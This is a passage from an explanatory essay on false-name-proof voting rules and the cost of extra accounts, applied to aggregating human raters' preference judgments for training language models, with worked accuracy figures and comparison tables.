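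Scaling people against one another also takes many participants. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers opinions on which everyone agrees if any two voters are comparable and every item has more than

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)²

voters. In the example with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L = 0.1 the guarantee requires more than 1,280 voters per item. With L = 0.01 it requires more than 12,800. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and the algorithm did well in tests with only 150 voters. Allouah and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off. They do suspect that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover the opinion of a mere majority of active voters when most people score only a few items.

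Mehestan's computation also grows quickly. In the worst case, it compares every pair of voters on every pair of items, so doubling the number of both voters and items multiplies the work by 16. Allouah and colleagues suggest updating the scales only occasionally, assuming that people's use of the scale changes slowly. A new account would then have to wait for its scale, a small additional delay for honest newcomers.

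## Voting rules that make extra accounts useless, and their cost

Tournesol's allowance limits what a person can gain by opening extra accounts, but it still leaves some reason to open them. A false-name-proof voting rule removes that reason entirely, but when accounts are free, the outcome under such a rule depends very little on how many people prefer each option.

### Two options and free accounts

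*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) characterizes the false-name-proof voting rules, including those that use chance, that are also neutral and satisfy participation. Neutral rules treat all options alike, and participation means that nobody gains by staying away. With two options, the most responsive of these rules is the unanimity rule, under which an option wins if all votes are for it, and otherwise a fair coin decides.

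A vote of 100 to 1 is therefore a coin toss, just like a vote of 1 to 1.

Conitzer and Yokoo check case by case that extra accounts are useless under this rule. If nobody else votes for B, a voter who prefers A needs only one vote to make A win. If others have voted for both options, a coin toss decides the outcome whatever she does. If all the others have voted for B, her first vote forces a coin toss and further votes change nothing.

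No rule can do better, and the proof is short. Let P(a, b) be the chance that A wins with a votes for A and b for B. Participation means that another vote for A can't lower P. False-name-proofness means that a voter who has already voted for A can't raise P by voting again. So once A has one vote, further votes for A change nothing, and the same is true of B. Therefore P(100, 1) = P(1, 1), which is one half by neutrality. The designer can still choose what happens when all votes agree, and the most responsive choice is to pick the option everyone voted for.

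Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show that the central step holds for any number of options. It requires protection only against identical copies, such as those made by someone who keeps reloading a web page and picking the same option. If voters can never gain by copying their votes or by staying away, a copied vote can't change the result. They also prove that no deterministic rule can combine these two properties with neutrality.

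A designer who doesn't want to use coin flips can give up neutrality instead. With two options, she can make one the default and keep it unless every vote is for the other. For a language model, the default might be the current version's answer. Extra accounts are then useless, but one person who likes the current answer can block a change that 100 others want.

### More options, and many features at once

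With more than two options, Conitzer's rules become even less responsive. The best of them picks two options at random, regardless of the votes, and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. If everyone has the same favourite among m options, it wins only if it is picked, which has probability 2/m. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so under this rule a response they all liked best would win between 22% and 50% of the time.

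Developers may also want to settle many yes-or-no questions about a model, such as whether it should joke, use lists or add warnings. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report a result by Fioravanti and Massó for this case, which assumes that whether a rater likes a feature doesn't depend on the model's other features. If a deterministic rule is strategyproof and false-name-proof, and could produce any combination of features, then it adopts each feature either whenever at least one rater votes for it or only when every rater does. Under the pessimistic median, by contrast, a majority of accounts decides each feature when the estimates are exact.

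This assumption can fail, since a rater might like a joke or a warning but find the two together tasteless. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if even one such preference is allowed alongside all those that fit the assumption, no rule without chance satisfies false-name-proofness and participation while also treating features alike, allowing every combination and using only each rater's favourite combination.

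### Options on a line

The outlook is somewhat better when the options lie on a line and each rater likes an option less the further it is from her ideal. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) characterizes the deterministic rules that are false-name-proof, treat accounts alike and never pick an option when another would be better for everyone. Each of these rules has a default point, fixed in advance. If the default lies between the lowest and highest reported ideals, the rule picks the default. Otherwise it picks the reported ideal closest to the default.

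In the earlier example, five raters wanted levels of formality of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With a default of 0.5, the result is 0.5. The rater who wanted 0.9 could move the median to 0.9 with four extra accounts, but those accounts have no effect under this rule, because the default still lies within the range of reports.

Now suppose that the other raters want 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, all above the default. Without her report, the result is 0.6. If she wants 0.9, reporting anything above 0.6 changes nothing, and reporting anything below 0.6 moves the result further from 0.9. If she wants 0.55, one honest report makes the result 0.55. A second account can't help her in either case.

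In terms of Moulin's theorem, this excludes the ordinary median, because all n − 1 fixed values must be equal, and their common value must not depend on how many accounts report.

This rule can serve most raters badly. Suppose nine raters want 1, one wants 0, and the default is 0. The result is 0, and the raters' distances from it add up to 9. The median would be 1, with a total distance of 1. If the default were 0.5, the rule's total distance would be 5.

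Todo and colleagues prove that every deterministic false-name-proof rule sometimes produces a total distance that exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of raters. Suppose one rater wants 0 and another wants 1. The result can't be at both points, so suppose it is some distance y > 0 from 0. Now suppose n − 1 raters want 0 and one wants 1. If this moved the result closer to 0, the rater who wanted 0 in the first case could have gained by opening n − 2 more accounts. The result must therefore stay at least y from 0, so the total distance is at least (n − 1)y, although choosing 0 would reduce it to 1.

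Choosing the outcome by lottery hardly helps. One false-name-proof lottery picks the lowest report a quarter of the time, the highest a quarter of the time, and the midpoint between them half the time. Its total distance can still be n/2 times the minimum, and every other false-name-proof lottery also has a worst case that grows with n.

If the developers care about the unhappiest rater instead of the total, requiring false-name-proofness doesn't weaken the worst-case guarantee. The largest distance from any rater to the result can be up to twice the smallest achievable, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less.

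### When an extra vote has a price

These results assume that accounts are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) give each voter one free vote and charge her c for each extra one. The cost is on the same scale as her utility, which is 1 if her preferred option wins and 0 if the other does. If c = 0.15, an extra vote benefits her only if it raises her preferred option's chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points. In this setting, a rule is false-name-proof if extra votes never gain a voter more than they cost her.

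Majority voting passes this test only if c is at least one half, because a vote that breaks a tie raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%. For lower prices, the best neutral rule that also satisfies participation is the following. If all votes agree, it follows them. Otherwise the option with more votes wins with probability

min(1, ½ + c × lead)

where the lead is the difference in votes. The table gives A's chance of winning when c = 0.15.

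| Votes for B | 1 vote for A | 2 votes for A | 3 votes for A | 4 votes for A | 5 votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 4 | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

The proof that no rule can be more responsive starts from a tie, where neutrality gives A a one-half chance of winning. If both sides already have votes, the next vote for A could be a second vote from one of A's supporters, so it may raise that chance by at most c. A lead of one can therefore give at most ½ + c, a lead of two at most ½ + 2c, and so on up to 1. The rule reaches this limit for every possible count of votes, so no other rule with the same properties can be more responsive at any count. Unanimous votes can be an exception because the first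 vote for an option is free, and the rule may respond to it by any amount.

The supporters of A and B don't need to be equally determined, and the second extra account may cost more or less than the first. But the designer must know the minimum price of an extra vote. Because c is the cost of an account divided by the value of winning, the designer has to use the c of the most motivated person. If an account costs 1 dollar, someone who would pay 10 dollars to win has a c of 0.1, and someone who would pay 1,000 dollars has a c of 0.001.

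Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule for three options, assuming that each option has at least one vote and that voters care only about their favourite. With c = 0.2, an option with three votes wins 73% of the time against two rivals with one vote each. They could not extend the formula to four or more options, so they propose computing a rule numerically for each case.

### Large votes, and groups that share the cost

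The costly-account rule uses chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), so at c = 0.15 any lead of four or more is decisive. As the number of voters grows, leads that small become rare, and the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches one. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either option, the rule at c = 0.15 picks the minority's choice about 6.3% of the time with 101 voters and about 2.0% of the time with 1,001.

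This good result depends on each person paying for her own extra votes. Suppose two voters prefer A, two prefer B, and each extra vote costs c = 0.15. If both of A's supporters agree to buy one more vote, A leads by four to two and its chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. They could also split the cost of a single extra vote, each paying 0.075 for a gain of 0.15.

To remove this temptation, the rule has to respond less to each vote as the group behind an option grows. If k supporters share the cost of a vote, each pays only c/k, so the vote may raise their chance by no more than that. For a votes against b, with a larger than b and b at least one, the best rule gives the leading option a chance of

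min(1, ½ + c × (1/b + 1/(b + 1) + … + 1/(a − 1)))

At c = 0.15, five votes to two now wins 66% of the time instead of 95%.

In large votes, the sum in brackets is close to the logarithm of a/b, so the result depends on the ratio of votes and a bigger electorate no longer helps. *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions* (Wagman, 2009) gives the full proof. If each option has between a third and two thirds of the support, the rule picks the minority's choice, in the limit, at least 40% of the time at c = 0.1 and at least 49% of the time at c = 0.01. When support is split two thirds to one third and c = 0.1, the logarithm gives a failure rate of about 43%. For the majority to win 95% of the time at c = 0.1, it would have to be about 90 times as large as the minority.

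The group rule assumes members can trust one another to pay. Strangers on a labelling platform may not be able to, but the managed teams of workers in the Outlier trade probably could.

### Five raters and one comparison

Developers usually collect only a few judgments on each comparison, so results that hold as the number of voters grows large have little bearing on labelling. Suppose one of two answers is better and five raters judge them independently, each with a 75% chance of being right. The following figures come from applying the rules' definitions to this case, not from any of the papers.

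All five raters are right 23.7% of the time, four are right 39.6% of the time, and three are right 26.4% of the time. Majority voting therefore picks the better answer 89.6% of the time. At c = 0.15, the costly-account rule picks it 81.6% of the time. The unanimity rule picks it 61.8% of the time, because the raters disagree in 76.2% of cases and a coin flip then decides.

A single rater would be right 75% of the time. Under the unanimity rule, asking five people is worse than asking one, and asking ten is worse still, at 52.8%. The group version at c = 0.15 is right 73.6% of the time, also slightly worse than one rater.

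The other columns of the table replace one of the five with a hostile rater who always votes for the worse answer.

| Rule | Five honest raters | One hostile, with one account | One hostile, with five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 89.6% | 73.8% | 0% |
| Costly-account rule, c = 0.15 | 81.6% | 65.1% | 13.2% |
| One account drawn at random | 75.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Unanimity | 61.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

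With five accounts, the hostile rater outvotes the other four raters under majority voting. The costly-account rule doesn't prevent her from opening those accounts either. Her four extra accounts lower the chance of a correct result by 51.9 percentage points, but they cost her as much as a 60-point drop is worth to her, so she would lose by opening them. If the outcome matters more to her than the designer assumed, she may open them anyway, and the rule then protects much less well than unanimity.

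Unanimity is the only rule in the table for which the last two columns match, but under that rule her first account alone makes the vote little better than a coin toss.

### One account serves many comparisons

A rater can use one labelling account for hundreds of comparisons, unlike a voter casting a ballot in a single election. If an account costs F and the rater uses it to vote on M comparisons that matter equally to her, each extra vote costs her only F/M. The voting rule therefore has to use F/M, rather than F, as the price of an extra vote.

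For five raters who are right 75% of the time, the accuracy of the costly-account rule is

61.8% + 131.8 percentage points × c

as long as c is no more than one sixth. Suppose an account costs 0.15 times what it is worth to her to decide one comparison.

| Comparisons per account | Price per extra vote | Accuracy with five honest raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 81.6% |
| 10 | 0.015 | 63.8% |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 62.0% |

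With 100 comparisons per account, the costly-account rule almost requires unanimity again. It beats using a single rater only if c is above 0.1, which means an account would have to cost a rater more than deciding ten comparisons is worth to her.

Adding raters wouldn't solve this in practice. At a price of 0.0015 per vote, a lead is decisive only if it is at least 334 votes, and no developer buys that many judgments on one pair. The outcome converges to the majority's choice only when many people vote on each decision, but preference data spreads its raters over many decisions, leaving few votes on each.

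Voting again from a second account also takes time, because the rater has to judge the pair again, or at least enter the judgment again. The time per comparison doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows. For an unpaid volunteer, it may be the larger part of the burden, but on a paid platform, wages may compensate for it.

Developers could instead treat the whole dataset as one vote, for example on whether the model should be humorous. Suppose 10,000 raters vote once each, and an account costs a thousandth of what the result is worth to the most motivated rater. A lead of 500 votes (52.5% to 47.5%) is then decisive. But if the same accounts vote on 15 such features, and that rater values them equally, the cost per vote falls to a fifteenth and the lead needed rises to 7,500 votes (87.5% to 12.5%).

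A rule that is false-name-proof for each comparison may also fail to be so for the whole dataset. Suppose the platform draws five accounts at random for every pair and applies the unanimity rule. If two of a rater's accounts are drawn for the same pair, the second is useless. But her extra accounts also let her vote on more pairs, and on each of them she can turn an otherwise unanimous vote into a coin toss. To prevent this, the platform would have to let everyone vote on every pair.

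### Later work on the price of an identity

Later papers let the cost of an extra identity vary. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, allow arbitrary costs for additional identities. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, point out that ordinary mechanism design in effect sets the cost of a second identity at infinity, while most work on false names sets it at zero. Their model covers both cases and the costs in between.

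In the simplest example, players divide a reward of 10 equally among all identities, and each identity costs 0.1. Against three other identities, a player with one identity earns 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and a player with two earns 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8. She does best with 14 identities, which earn her about 6.8.

Influence is divided here in the same way as money is under equal weights for accounts. In the running example, the tenth rater's second account raises her share from 10% to 18.2%, and each further account adds less. So no extra account is worth buying if it costs more than 8.2% of what full control of the model is worth to her. With 10,000 raters, a price of about 0.01% of that value is enough to deter her, or $100 if full control is worth $1 million to her. Larger pools therefore make equal weighting safer at a given price, provided nobody values control too highly.

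For settings where identities are free, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna remove the incentive to create extra ones by shrinking the total reward as more identities join. Developers could do something similar by giving some of the weight to a default, such as the model's existing behaviour. A second account is useless only if the weight per account falls by at least half whenever another account joins. If a lone rater has full weight, two accounts can have at most half each, and three can have at most a quarter each. Ten accounts can have at most 1/512 each, or about 2% together, which leaves at least 98% to the default.

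They also show that some rules stop being false-name-proof if a player can publicly bind her false identities to a strategy in advance. They note that supply and demand set the price when people buy identities from a third party. A designer who relies on the price of an account would have to watch that market.

*Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* drops the goal of complete prevention. It assumes that each voter has a random number of identities and that the designer can influence this number, for example with tests that separate humans from machines. The designer aims for a high chance of the correct result and a statistical test of how far to trust it. This may suit labelling better than a guarantee against every possible voter, but the statistical test is only as good as the estimate of how many accounts people have.

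### Checking some of the accounts

Conitzer and Yokoo describe another method, in which the organizers check identities after the vote, and only as many as the result requires. Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40. The organizers ask 41 of A's voters to prove who they are. If one person holds several of these accounts, she can answer for only one of them. The organizers delete any account that doesn't answer and start again with the remaining votes. If all 41 answer, A has more real supporters than B has accounts, so A wins, and the other 59 accounts never have to identify themselves.

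With five raters and a result of three to two, the organizers would have to check all three accounts on the winning side. But one check covers all of an account's comparisons, so the large number of comparisons per account, which makes the costly-account rule so weak, reduces the number of checks needed per decision. The method keeps majority voting and its 89.6% accuracy as long as one person can't answer in other people's names, but the Outlier trade supplies such names.

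### What volume weighting keeps and gives up

Split-neutrality, which weighting by volume achieves, asks for much less than false-name-proofness, because a rater may still gain by doing more work.

Weighting by volume keeps far more of the information in the judgments than the unanimity rule does. Suppose developers collect many similar comparisons, and raters prefer the better kind of answer 75% of the time. If every judgment enters the loss separately, the Bradley-Terry fit scores the better kind about 1.10 points higher. If the developers use the unanimity rule to reduce each group of five judgments to one label, only 61.8% of the labels favour the better kind, and its lead falls to about 0.48 points.

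The coin tosses don't reverse the preference, so a large enough dataset would still reveal it. But to be equally sure which kind of answer raters prefer, the developers would need about 5.6 times as many labels. Each label takes five judgments, so they would have to buy about 28 times as many judgments.

Volume weighting doesn't stop a rater from judging the same pair from several accounts, but doing so from three accounts takes three times the work. The rater is then limited by working time instead of the price of an account, and the time needed per comparison doesn't fall as an account is used for more comparisons.

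In return, the developers give up equal influence for each person. The rater with 1,000 comparisons keeps her 52.6% of the influence. Someone who can spend a week labeling has more influence than someone who can spend an hour, and a company that pays people to label has more than either.
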